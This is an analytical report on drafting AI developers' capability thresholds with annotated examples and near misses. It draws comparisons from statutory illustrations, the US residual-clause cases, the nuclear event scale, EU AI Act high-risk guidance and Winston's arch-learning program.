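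Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. It was unclear whether a gain of that size meant the model would "significantly help", partly because the phrase is vague. A pair of worked trials like the cookery school's would have made it less vague. The larger difficulty was that making a weapon takes much more than a good plan, and nobody knew how much of the gain would carry over to laboratory work, which no example could have shown.

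A developer that acts when it "cannot rule out" a capability reverses the if-then rule in its threshold table by applying the safeguards unless it has shown that the model lacks the capability. The wording of the threshold then matters somewhat less, because the company no longer has to decide exactly where the threshold lies before acting. But the company must also define what counts as ruling a capability out.

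OpenAI was fairly exact about cybersecurity. It set three tests and treated passing all of them as necessary but not sufficient for the High level. A model that failed any one could therefore be placed below High, as GPT-5.2-Codex was because it lacked consistency, but a model that passed all three remained in doubt. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to do so. OpenAI had no equivalent tests for autonomy, and the February dispute would have been smaller if it had. Examples could serve this purpose too, but they would have to describe sufficient and insufficient *evidence* that a model lacks a capability, rather than describe a dangerous model.

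### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic's old threshold for AI research automation looked more concrete than "significantly help". A model crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Everyone at the company had met such researchers, and applying the threshold didn't involve weapons, novices or hypothetical attackers.

At first, Anthropic could rely largely on automated tests, because models that failed them could clearly not do an entry-level researcher's job. As scores rose, it relied more on staff opinion. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it surveyed 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude for coding. Their median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity. Two said, with caveats, that it was close to a complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, but none of the 18 thought it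 could fully automate the role.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer help rule out the threshold. The determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five at first gave answers suggesting that the model could already be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, or soon would be. When Anthropic questioned those five again, it found that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported that, after this follow-up, none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement within three months, given better tools around it.

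Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had surveyed its own employees and had gone back only to those whose answers pointed towards stronger safeguards. The second complaint is more serious, because some of the other eleven might have had a harder threshold in mind or become less pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic did not ask them. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* accepts Brown's criticism but also quotes Calvin's reply that it applies at least equally to OpenAI's own judgement about autonomy.

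The follow-up still showed that the wording was ambiguous. Sixteen people who knew the job and the model well answered a question about an apparently concrete threshold, and some of them answered a different question from the one Anthropic meant to ask. "Automate the work" can mean doing most of an entry-level researcher's tasks when assigned them, or it can mean holding the job for months, which includes choosing what to do next and noticing when a project has gone wrong. A model might pass the first test long before the second. An example of a near miss would probably have removed much of this ambiguity. A model that doubles the output of everyone who uses it but needs a person to set its direction each morning does not cross the threshold, because someone would still have to fill the post.

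The wording would still have been vague, because real entry-level researchers also need direction, and how much they need is a matter of degree. Evidence would still have been scarce, because the employees had used Opus 4.6 only briefly and had to guess what it could do with tools that did not yet exist.

Anthropic tried to avoid the question by committing to write sabotage risk reports on its newest models, to the standard that the threshold would have triggered, whether or not they had crossed it. Later that month it replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with the present two-part one. With the same revision, it admitted that preset levels had proved ambiguous. The five employees' answers show that, for research automation, "ambiguous" was also accurate in the narrow sense.

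### Would independent readers agree?

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored the text of twelve of the frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was that frameworks didn't specify capability thresholds at which a company would pause development. A low score shows that a framework is missing something, but the scores don't measure how often two people would read the same threshold differently.

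Close readings suggest where the wording might leave a case undecided. OpenAI's High threshold for biology specifies a novice user but, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, not whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't specify a user. A model that automates an attack for a professional, who picks the target and recognises a dead end, may be of little use to a teenager with a one-line request. Evaluators who assume different users could therefore reach different determinations from the same test logs. An example could fix this by describing the user. The commentary also raises the worry that a model might make human hackers far more effective well before it "automates" anything, and so do great harm without reaching the cybersecurity threshold. An example of a dangerous assistant that automates nothing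 would expose this gap in the criterion, but the drafters would then have to change the criterion or let the example override it.

No published study appears to have had several independent raters judge from the same evidence whether a model had crossed a particular threshold. Anthropic's surveys come closest, but the respondents were colleagues who drew on their own experience of the model, so differences in their answers could come from different evidence, different interpretations, or both.

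The filters that screen conversations provide some related evidence. OpenAI wrote a taxonomy that separates low-risk cyber requests, high-risk ones and harmful actions, and had security experts label difficult cases. When testers looked for dangerous exchanges that the filter had missed, a report counted only if two expert labellers agreed, and 132 of 279 reports led to confirmed misses. The company did not publish how often the labellers disagreed, but it warned that experts using the same taxonomy may still differ on edge cases, and that calibration and training reduce these differences but don't eliminate them. The LessWrong review replies that occasional disagreement matters less than whether the labels reliably catch what is dangerous, since experts who agree can miss the same dangers.

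## What do statutes and regulations do with examples?

Like the drafters of capability thresholds, legislators write general terms that other people must apply to cases nobody foresaw. Some legislatures have printed examples beside those terms since the nineteenth century. Their practice is relevant to how much threshold drafters should settle in advance and whether the example or the surrounding text should govern when the two conflict.

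### Settling the content before or after

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because the legislature sets the number in advance, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides what counts as excessive when it judges a particular driver. "Significantly help" is also a standard, though the developer, rather than a court, decides what counts as significant help.

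The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why legislators cannot turn every standard into a rule. He imagined a ban on taking vehicles into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but readers may hesitate over a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra" of doubtful cases, where whoever applies the rule has to choose. He traced this to two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim" (quoted in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo 2026, an essay comparing judges with AI models). Legislators who never pictured an electric toy car have also never decided how much of the park's quiet they would give up for the children who want to drive one. Likewise, when OpenAI wrote "of all severity levels", it may have had no view about a model that finds only moderate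 flaws, because it had not imagined one.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller replied that even a word's core meaning depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban would stop veterans from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it doesn't threaten anyone's peace or safety. Readers would learn more about the ban from seeing the truck listed as a near miss, with that reason, than from a longer definition of "vehicle".

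How much a law should settle in advance depends partly on the effort needed to write and apply it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically take more effort to create, while standards take more effort to interpret and apply. Suppose a rule takes *F* more hours to write than a standard and saves *s* hours each time someone applies it. After *n* applications, the rule has saved time overall if *n* × *s* > *F*. If it takes 200 extra hours to write and saves 10 each time, it breaks even at the twentieth application, which a speed limit reaches on its first morning.

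Precise wording can be worth drafting even for a capability threshold that is rarely applied, because it prevents mistakes as well as saving hours. A developer makes only a few determinations a year and may rewrite the threshold before it has made twenty. But if clearer wording cuts the chance of a wrong determination by one percentage point, and a wrong determination would cost $1 billion, the wording saves $10 million on average each time, and one use could cover the cost of drafting. High stakes also make a misplaced line more harmful, because a precise rule repeats the expensive mistake each time it is applied. They therefore favour early precision only on points where the drafters know what they want.

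Kaplow also observed that people follow a law's content more closely when they can easily work it out before they act. Developers need to know where a threshold lies long before they make a determination, because they have to plan training runs and build safeguards months ahead. This makes a clear text useful on more occasions.

But his analysis assumes that the cost of compliance is public knowledge. A developer knows far better than any outsider what a month's delay would cost it, and a loose standard gives it room to act on that knowledge. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) accepts that broad standards can suit an uncertain future, but argues that their value depends on the institutions that guard against misinterpretation. A company that interprets its own framework has much weaker checks than courts, which have appeals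 and published precedents, so the usual case for leaving content open is somewhat weaker for company frameworks.

Examples let drafters compromise by settling a few points early and leaving the rest until later, as the cookery school did with its two trials. This is possible because, as Kaplow (2012) sets out in *General Characteristics of Rules*, how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour is separate from when somebody supplies that detail.

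### Examples inside the law

In 1837 a commission led by Thomas Babington Macaulay completed a draft penal code for British India, which became law in 1860. Many of its definitions were followed by short examples, called "illustrations". Two of the illustrations for theft involve rings, and both include the reason for the result. A man who dishonestly removes a ring from a table in its owner's house commits theft, because the ring is in the owner's possession. A man who picks up a ring lying on the high road does not, because nobody possesses it, though he may be guilty of another offence. India replaced the code in 2024, and the new code also has illustrations of this kind.

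Macaulay defended the illustrations by arguing that a definition precise enough for a criminal court would often be hard for ordinary people to follow. With illustrations, he wrote, the code would be "at once a statute book and a collection of decided cases", with the cases decided by the legislature, which knew what it meant. But he insisted that the definitions contained the whole law and that the illustrations added nothing to it. That claim is hard to maintain when a definition has two readings and an illustration fits only one. In a 1916 case about a similarly drafted evidence law, the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for the British colonies, gave illustrations more weight than Macaulay had claimed for them. It held that only "a very special case" would justify rejecting an illustration as inconsistent with its section.

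Many sections of the US Treasury's tax regulations end with numbered examples, each giving a taxpayer's circumstances, the result and the provision that produces it.

Britain's *Consumer Credit Act 1974* comes closer still to an annotated threshold. One schedule sets out examples under the headings "Facts" and "Analysis". In one example, a bank lends a man £2,000 for a car and stipulates that it will pay the seller directly. The analysis classes this as restricted-use credit and adds that it would have been unrestricted-use credit without the stipulation. The example therefore provides both a positive case and a near miss, and identifies the fact that separates them.

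Another example involves a loan exactly at the statutory limit. A customer acquires goods on hire purchase for £7,500, of which £1,000 is a deposit and £1,500 is the charge for credit. The credit is therefore £7,500 − (£1,500 + £1,000) = £5,000, which was then the ceiling for a consumer credit agreement. The analysis places the agreement inside the Act, making clear that the ceiling includes a loan of exactly that size. The drafters also admitted doubt, writing only that a court "might well" find an implied right to an overdraft when a bank has let a customer overdraw for years without any explicit agreement.

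Official guidance usually gives examples a modest role. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Plain English Manual* (1993), written for the drafters of Australian federal law, lists them with notes and graphics as "readability aids". Cormacain's (2018) thesis on how legislation should be written recommends them where they help citizens understand the law.

Drafters in the Australian state of Victoria learned to be careful with statutory examples. A 2002 bill made it an offence to do anything intended to cause a major disruption to a property auction. In its first example, Fred interrupts the bidding to announce a football result, and the auctioneer soon resumes. In the second, Harry sets off a stink bomb and the auction stops for half an hour. According to the bill, only Harry had caused a major disruption, and so he had committed the offence. The examples explained "major" rather well,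 but the conclusion that Harry was guilty went too far, since he might have had a defence. The examples were dropped before the bill became law. Similarly, an example attached to a capability threshold can establish that a model crosses the threshold, but not that the overall risk is unacceptable, because that depends on matters outside the example.

### Which prevails, the example or the text?

Under section 188 of Britain's *Consumer Credit Act 1974*, the Act's examples illustrate its terminology and are not exhaustive. If an example conflicts with another provision, "that other provision shall prevail". The Treasury may add or amend examples by order.

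Australia once had much the same rule for all its federal statutes. In 2009, section 15AD of the *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* provided that an inconsistent example gave way to the provision it illustrated. In the December 2024 compilation of the Act, the section instead provides that an example "may extend the operation of the provision". Under Victoria's equivalent, an example may extend a provision's meaning "but does not limit" it, a qualification the federal section lacks.

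The difference would matter to the cookery school if it had listed the robot arm as a positive example. Under a British clause, a teacher could still object that the robot is not "helping" anyone to cook, and if the rule's wording does exclude it, pupils can use it unsupervised. Under an Australian clause, the example extends the rule to the robot, so a teacher must be present.

Victoria treats near misses differently from positive examples. Suppose the school had listed as harmless an assistant that its criterion plainly covers. The criterion would prevail in Victoria, as it would in Britain, because the example cannot limit it. This asymmetry suits safety thresholds. A developer could not escape a published positive example by reading its criterion narrowly, and a careless near miss could not exempt a dangerous model. The drawback is that a near miss gives a developer less assurance that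 a similar model falls below the threshold.

Even if the text prevails when it conflicts with an example, the example can still resolve an ambiguity. When the words allow two readings and the example fits only one, readers can choose that reading without overriding the text. An example exempting models without long-range autonomy could have settled OpenAI's disputed misalignment requirement this way. Under a British-style clause, though, the Midas Project could have answered that the requirement had only one reading and the example contradicted it. The two sides would then have argued over whether the text was ambiguous. An example with authority to *limit* the requirement would have ended the dispute.

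Leaving out the clause is risky. He et al. describe an American canon, or maxim of interpretation, under which neither of two truly contradictory provisions has effect if the legislature adopted them together. A court would first look for another way to resolve the contradiction, but a framework with contradictory text and examples would raise the question of whether either has effect.

Letting the text prevail also protects readers from outdated examples. The examples in the British schedule can be amended by order, but a copy current to August 2026 still refers to the £5,000 ceiling. The Act's limit was £25,000 from 1998 and was removed in 2008, according to HSF Kramer's *The Consumer Credit Act 1974* (2015). A reader who relied on the examples would think a £6,000 loan fell outside the Act.

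Sometimes an example is wrong from the start. In *Walton v. Commissioner* (US Tax Court, 2000), Audrey Walton had put about $100 million of Walmart shares into each of two trusts. Each trust was to pay an annuity for two years, to her or to her estate if she died sooner, and anything left over would go to her daughters. The taxable gift was the value of the shares minus the value of what she kept. That gift was close to nothing if the law counted the full two years of payments as hers, but about $3.8 million per trust if it counted only payments during her lifetime.

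An example in the Treasury's regulation, with facts very like hers, supported the larger figure. The example had been in place for about eight years when the court held that it was an unreasonable interpretation of the statute and therefore invalid. The tax authority accepted the decision in 2003, and the Treasury later rewrote the example. Removing it required a higher text to test it against, a party with money at stake and an independent court. Generally, no higher text defines the thresholds in a developer's framework, so a bad example there would be harder to remove.

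### Lists that narrow the words around them

Examples can also narrow a rule that its drafters meant to be broad. Under the canon *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), courts read a general phrase after a list of specific things as covering only things of that kind. A 1919 US statute on transporting stolen vehicles covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". William McBoyle had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1931. The Court conceded that "vehicle" could mean something that travels by air, but held that such a careful list of motor vehicles could not be read to include aircraft. *Statutory Interpretation*, a law-review article on plain meaning, notes that the Court alluded to the canon without expressly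 invoking it. Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945.

Under the companion canon, *expressio unius*, mentioning one thing implies the exclusion of others. If a framework's only examples concern viruses and nerve agents, a developer could argue that the framework doesn't cover a model that helps with toxins.

Drafters can block this inference fairly easily. According to *Reading Law* (Scalia and Garner, 2012), the verb "include" introduces examples rather than an exhaustive list. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered a disability statute that let employers adopt job requirements that "may include" a rule against endangering other people at work. The Court upheld a regulation that extended this to workers who would endanger themselves, partly because "may include" did not suggest a closed list. The non-exhaustive clauses in the British and Australian Acts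 have the same effect.

They do less about *ejusdem generis*, because a list can be open to new members and still admit only members of the same kind, as the 1919 statute did. Drafters who want breadth can put the general words before the examples and add that those words apply "whether or not" a case resembles the examples. They can also state which common feature matters. Cars, trucks and motorcycles are all self-propelled and all travel on land, so a reader could not tell from the list alone whether Congress meant all self-propelled vehicles or only land vehicles. A note that self-propulsion was decisive and the medium of travel irrelevant would have covered McBoyle's aeroplane. American courts met the same difficulty in a statute that defined violent felonies partly by listing four crimes.

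### Can a case guide anyone without a rule?

Any list of cases fits several classes, so legal theorists have disputed whether cases can guide anyone by themselves. Hart described a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son to watch the right way to behave. The boy might wonder whether he must use the same hand, move at the same speed or put the hat under the seat. Hart concluded that general language is also unclear in borderline cases, so teaching by example and teaching by rule differ less than they seem to.

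The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument for starting from cases. In a 1995 article he pointed out that people often agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people may all want to protect endangered species, some because they think humans owe it to nature, some because they want stable ecosystems, and some because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. If they had to settle the philosophy first, they might not agree to protect any species. Sunstein thought judges reason in a similar way, by comparing new cases with decided ones and giving fairly modest reasons.

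This is attractive for a safety framework. One member of a drafting committee may think uplift matters because it increases the number of possible attackers, and another because it makes each attack more likely to succeed. They could argue for months about how to define "significantly" and still quickly agree that a model crosses the threshold if it raises novices' success rate from 4 in 20 to 16 in 20.

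Larry Alexander, another legal theorist, replied in 1996, and later at length with Emily Sherwin, that cases cannot do this. Any two cases are alike in countless respects and different in countless others, so a judge needs some rule or principle to pick out the relevant ones. If the judge has one, the rule decides the new case and the comparison adds nothing. If not, the judge is following a hunch. Caputo raises the related difficulty that several rules may fit the precedents equally well, and says the judge must then turn to considerations such as justice or policy. A developer in that position, with a model ready for release, might well let the release date influence its choice of rule.

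Alexander's objection is strong against bare examples. An evaluator who sees only the novices' scores of 4 and 16 might conclude that the threshold depends on the gap of 12, the final score of 16, or the assisted group scoring four times as high. A later trial with scores of 1 and 5 would cross the threshold only on the third reading, if a gap of 4 counts as small.

Annotating the examples meets much of this objection, as it did at the cookery school, because it supplies the missing rule about which similarities matter. Scott Brewer, who wrote on legal analogy at about the same time as Alexander, held that a good analogy always rests on an "analogy-warranting rule", which the reasoner discovers by looking at the cases. In an annotation, the people who chose the cases write that rule down.

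Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, show one way to find such features without a theory to derive them from. In six workshops, they asked 20 legal experts what affected their view of a suitable answer to legal questions that people might ask an AI system. For a question from the owner of a mobile game who sells players' data, the experts named factors such as whether any players were minors and whether the advertisers also collected data. A language model then rewrote the question, varying one factor at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the owner. Threshold drafters could produce near misses in the same way, starting from a test result and varying one feature until the committee's verdict changes.

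The example is worth keeping even when the annotation contains the rule, though Alexander could still ask why. "The gap between the groups decides" does not specify how large a gap is enough, and the worked case gives one that is. A number could also show what is enough, but the committee would have to agree on exactly where to put it, while an example requires agreement only about a case well clear of the line.

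Annotation also removes some of the advantage that Sunstein claimed for cases. The committee members who agreed about the novices in minutes may disagree about why, and annotation forces them to choose a reason. If they write too little, evaluators will have to guess again, but they may never finish writing a full theory. Sunstein allowed that people who disagree about fundamental theory can often agree on low-level reasons, which suggests the annotation should stop there. For example, both members could accept "Added help counts, total help does not" without deciding whether the number of attackers or the success of each attack matters more. A model that gives many people a little help each would reopen that disagreement, and the example would not settle it.

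## Has a level of risk been defined by example before, and with what result?

For about thirty years, a US federal statute defined a level of danger by listing four crimes and adding any other crime that posed a serious risk. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the general part as too vague. Nuclear regulators and the European Commission have also used examples to mark levels of risk, but they gave reasons for them.

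### Four crimes and the word "otherwise"

Under the Armed Career Criminal Act of 1984, a felon caught with a gun faced at least 15 years in prison, instead of at most 10, if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. One part of the definition of a violent felony covered burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, as well as any crime that "otherwise" creates "a serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else. Lawyers call the last part the residual clause. The definition therefore had four positive examples and a criterion, but no near misses or annotations.

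Judges applied the clause to a crime as the law defined it, regardless of what the defendant had done. They had to picture an "ordinary case" of the crime and decide whether it was dangerous enough. The Supreme Court did this four times between 2007 and 2011.

In *James*, the Supreme Court held that the clause covered attempted burglary under Florida law, because the risk was comparable to that of the closest crime on the list, completed burglary. This test is little use for a crime that doesn't closely resemble any on the list. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, asked whether drunk driving was more like burglary, arson, extortion or a crime with explosives.

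The Court considered that crime a year later, in *Begay*, and held that the clause did not cover drunk driving. A crime had to resemble the listed ones in kind as well as in degree of risk, and drunk driving was not typically "purposeful, violent, and aggressive". In *Chambers*, the Court excluded failure to report to prison. It relied mainly on a statistical report which found that such offenders were not significantly more likely than others to attack or resist the people who came to arrest them. No comparable report exists for most crimes.

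In *Sykes*, the Court held that fleeing from the police by car was also covered. It relied on common sense, used statistics to confirm the result, and limited the *Begay* test to crimes of strict liability, negligence and recklessness. But the Indiana offence in *Sykes* included everything from a high-speed chase to failing to stop immediately at an officer's signal, and one cannot tell by common sense which of these is the ordinary case.

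The four decisions had in effect added annotated examples to the statute, two inside the clause and two outside it. They did little to settle the next case because the Court kept changing its mind about which feature mattered. A developer could have the same problem if it published its reasons for each determination but chose them anew each time.

### Why the list did not help

Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions included possession of a short-barrelled shotgun in Minnesota. Lower courts had counted it as a violent felony, and he had received a 15-year sentence. Scalia, writing for six of the nine justices, found that the clause left judges unsure how to estimate the risk posed by an imagined ordinary case of a crime, and how much risk made a crime a violent felony.

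The four examples did little to resolve the second uncertainty, because the same crime can be more or less dangerous. A burglar may enter an occupied home at night or an empty one by day, and an extortionist may threaten violence in person or post a letter threatening to reveal a secret. Readers who picture the milder versions will set the minimum risk much lower than readers who picture the worse ones. The examples also left it unclear how directly a crime had to lead to injury. Burglary was on the list even though breaking into a house does not itself hurt anyone, so a more remote danger could apparently count, but the list did not indicate how remote. This made it hard to decide whether keeping a shotgun in a cupboard, for example, should count.

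Scalia thought the list made the clause harder to understand. He wrote that the phrase "shades of red" is clear enough alone but becomes confusing at the end of a list that includes light pink and navy blue.

Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that all four listed crimes carry a serious potential risk, and that if some of them seem fairly mild, the statute sets a "low baseline level for risk". This is a reasonable way to read a list of positive examples, since anything at least as dangerous as the mildest one should also count. But to apply it, a judge must know how dangerous the mildest example is, and that depends on which burglary the judge has in mind.

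Alito's other proposal, to judge what each defendant actually did, deals with this better. If one crime leads to injury in 10% of cases and another in 90%, judges who consider only the ordinary case may let off a dangerous offender convicted of the first and penalise a harmless one convicted of the second. According to the case record, Johnson had kept his shotgun in a car in a public car park while dealing drugs, and the risk of that is easier to assess than the risk of shotgun possession in general.

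Alito also argued that the clause should be upheld because it clearly covered some crimes, such as attempted rape. The majority answered that a law can be too vague even if it clearly covers some cases. Two other justices, Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas, agreed with Alito that judges could apply the clause, but disagreed with his conclusion that it covered Johnson's shotgun offence.

Thomas relied partly on something close to a near miss. *James* had distinguished attempted burglary from possessing burglary tools, which does not carry the same risk of a violent confrontation. Thomas reasoned that a shotgun, like the tools, endangers other people only if its owner then decides to use it. If Congress had included that contrast and that reason alongside the four crimes, Johnson's case would probably have been easy.

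The list was only part of the problem. The majority put more weight on the imagined ordinary case, and SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2015) asked whether that approach was the real problem. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar clause that had no list of crimes. *Johnson* is therefore poor evidence that examples make a definition worse, and better evidence that bare examples cannot fix a definition that depends on imagined conduct. The decision also left the four listed crimes in force, so the examples still worked for the cases they named and failed only as a guide to others.

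Capability thresholds often depend on imagined conduct too. An evaluator deciding whether a model would "significantly help" novices has to picture an ordinary novice and an ordinary attempt. A list such as "troubleshooting laboratory work, finding software flaws, planning attacks" would have the same flaw as the statute, because each entry covers both trivial and alarming cases. The cookery school's positive example avoids this by describing the people, the comparison group and the size of the gap.

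### Rating nuclear accidents

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale uses examples alongside much more detailed criteria. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. Level 0 is for events of no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. An event that meets criteria at more than one level gets the highest of those levels.

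*International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a summary by India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, pairs a description of each level with real events. Level 7 is a "major release" with widespread effects on health and the environment, as at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Level 6 is a "significant release" likely to require all the planned countermeasures, as at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union in 1957. These descriptions are no more exact than those in AI developers' frameworks, and someone who had only this summary would struggle to rate a new accident whose severity fell between Kyshtym's and Chernobyl's.

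The IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009) supplies the missing method. For large releases, raters convert each radioactive substance into the amount of iodine-131 that would do comparable harm, then add up the results. Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. In April 2011, Japan's regulator estimated that Fukushima had released about 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137, which the method multiplies by 40:

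130,000 + (40 × 6,100) = 374,000

The total is well above the minimum for level 7. This calculation places every release on one scale and shows how far each is from the threshold, which Alito's mildest-example rule could not do. Anyone who disputes the rating can challenge a particular estimate.

The people who maintain the scale can also remove examples. A correction to the IAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) User's Manual* (2001) deletes Example 20. This didn't require a lawsuit, whereas Audrey Walton had to go to court to get rid of the Treasury's mistaken example about her kind of trust.

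Countries rate their own nuclear events, and the ratings can change substantially, as they did after the Fukushima accident. Japan provisionally rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011. Within days, the French nuclear safety authority put it at level 6. Japan raised its rating to level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. Much of the change came from better estimates of the release, which clearer definitions of the levels could not have provided in the first week. But Japan also rated the reactors separately in March and the whole site together in April, and whether several damaged reactors count as one event is a matter of definition. The scale's procedure allows for revision, since according to an IAEA leaflet, a final rating follows the provisional one, with an explanation of any difference.

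One country's changing ratings are weak evidence about consistency in general. The encyclopaedia article *International Nuclear Event Scale* notes that the severity of a nuclear accident is more open to interpretation than the strength of an earthquake, which instruments can measure. A capability threshold may be even harder to judge, because raters assess a radioactive release after it has happened, whereas evaluators of a model mostly estimate what people could do with it later.

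### Europe's examples on both sides of the line

The European Commission has used paired examples for two definitions under the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, it published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose, a status that places special duties on their developers. The guidelines' rough test is whether training took more than 10²³ calculations and whether the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A language model trained on a broad range of text with 10²⁴ calculations counts as general-purpose. A model trained with the same number of calculations solely to transcribe speech passes the rough test but does not count, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The examples show that breadth matters more than the number of calculations, but they concern how general a model is, not how dangerous it is.

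The other definition is of a level of risk. The Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, policing and education, and Article 6(5) requires the European Commission to list practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months later than expected.

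The section on recruitment alone has twenty examples. Nine are high-risk and six fall outside the category. The other five, such as a tool that schedules interviews, fall within it but are exempt because they hardly affect the decision. Nearly all the examples come with a reason. For instance, a system that ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk, while one that ranks vacancies for a candidate is not, because the candidate, not the employer, controls it.

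In a third example, a system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk if an employment agency runs it. It does much the same thing as the candidate's own tool, so the main difference is who controls it. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives a similar pair from policing, where predicting that a particular person will become a victim of crime is high-risk but predicting crime at a location is not.

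At least one annotation is inconsistent. The draft exempts a tool that organises CVs in a database, describing the task as "narrow procedural" but citing the exemption for preparatory tasks. The tool is exempt either way, but a company with a slightly different tool would not know which exemption to check it against.

These examples at least share a common feature, which the American list lacked. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies it as material influence on decisions about individuals. But "material" is also a matter of degree, and BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a response from a software industry group, asks for objective thresholds for it. BSA also wants to exempt systems that check whether applicants have the experience a recruiter has specified. The draft classifies as high-risk a tool that searches for candidates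 by criteria such as years of experience, so BSA is asking the Commission to narrow the high-risk category as well as clarify it.

Other comments also focused on particular examples. BSA complained that the section on water supply has only high-risk examples, and concluded that the Commission was treating water more strictly than other infrastructure. The Commission may simply not have written any examples of water supply systems that fall just short of high-risk. DIHK, which represents German chambers of commerce, asked for more positive and negative examples from specific sectors. Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups generally feared the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk.

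The digital-rights group CDT Europe thought several exclusions too generous, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. It also argued that some examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. The draft's general text says a provider cannot escape the category "simply by adding" human involvement, so if CDT Europe is right, those examples contradict the text. Neither is binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

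These disputes are a good sign for the method. Companies and campaigners disagreed about specific cases while the European Commission could still change them, and before any company's decision depended on the answer. By contrast, the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began after OpenAI had released the model.

The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that there is no formal timetable, while *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, expected adoption by the end of the year. The examples will not be tested in practice for some time, because the duties for uses such as recruitment begin in December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

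### The three compared

| | US residual clause | Nuclear event scale | EU high-risk list (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given? | None in the statute; the Court's own reasons kept changing | Yes, through a rating method and worked examples | Yes, for nearly every example |
| Near misses? | None in the statute | Events at neighbouring levels do part of this work, but differ in many ways | Yes, some of them closely matched |
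| Who could add examples? | Congress, by amending the list; courts, by deciding cases | The international bodies that maintain the manual | The Commission, which collects cases from companies, authorities and others |
| What followed? | Nine years of conflicting decisions, then the Court struck the clause down | Use since 1990, with some ratings revised | Objections to particular examples; no duties yet |

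The definitions with reasons and near misses have worked better so far, but people have also had less reason to contest them. A defendant facing five or more extra years in prison under the American statute will contest every doubtful word. A country that rates an accident one level higher suffers mainly embarrassment, and nobody has yet had to comply with the European list. A capability threshold is closer to the American statute in this respect, because a release worth a great deal of money may depend on it.

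## What do examples and near misses teach that a definition does not?

The American statute listed four crimes that counted but gave no examples of crimes that fell just short. Fourteen years before Congress passed it, Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, had written a computer program that could learn a great deal from such near misses. He described it in his doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. In the best-known exercise, the program learned what an arch is from a few arrangements of toy blocks.

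### The arch and the near miss

The teacher first shows the program an arch, in which two upright blocks stand apart and a third lies across them. The program turns this into a network of parts and relations, one of which is that each upright supports the top block. It cannot yet tell which facts matter, such as whether the uprights have to support the top block or just happen to.

Next, the teacher shows the program the same three blocks with the top one no longer resting on the uprights, and labels this "not an arch". The program compares the two networks and finds that only the support relations have disappeared, so it changes "supports" to "must support". In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, Winston stresses that the program has "learned something definite from a single example", without needing thousands of trials.

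In the third arrangement, the top block is back in place but the uprights touch. The teacher again labels it "not an arch". The network differs from the original arch's only in having one extra relation, so the program adds the condition "must not touch".

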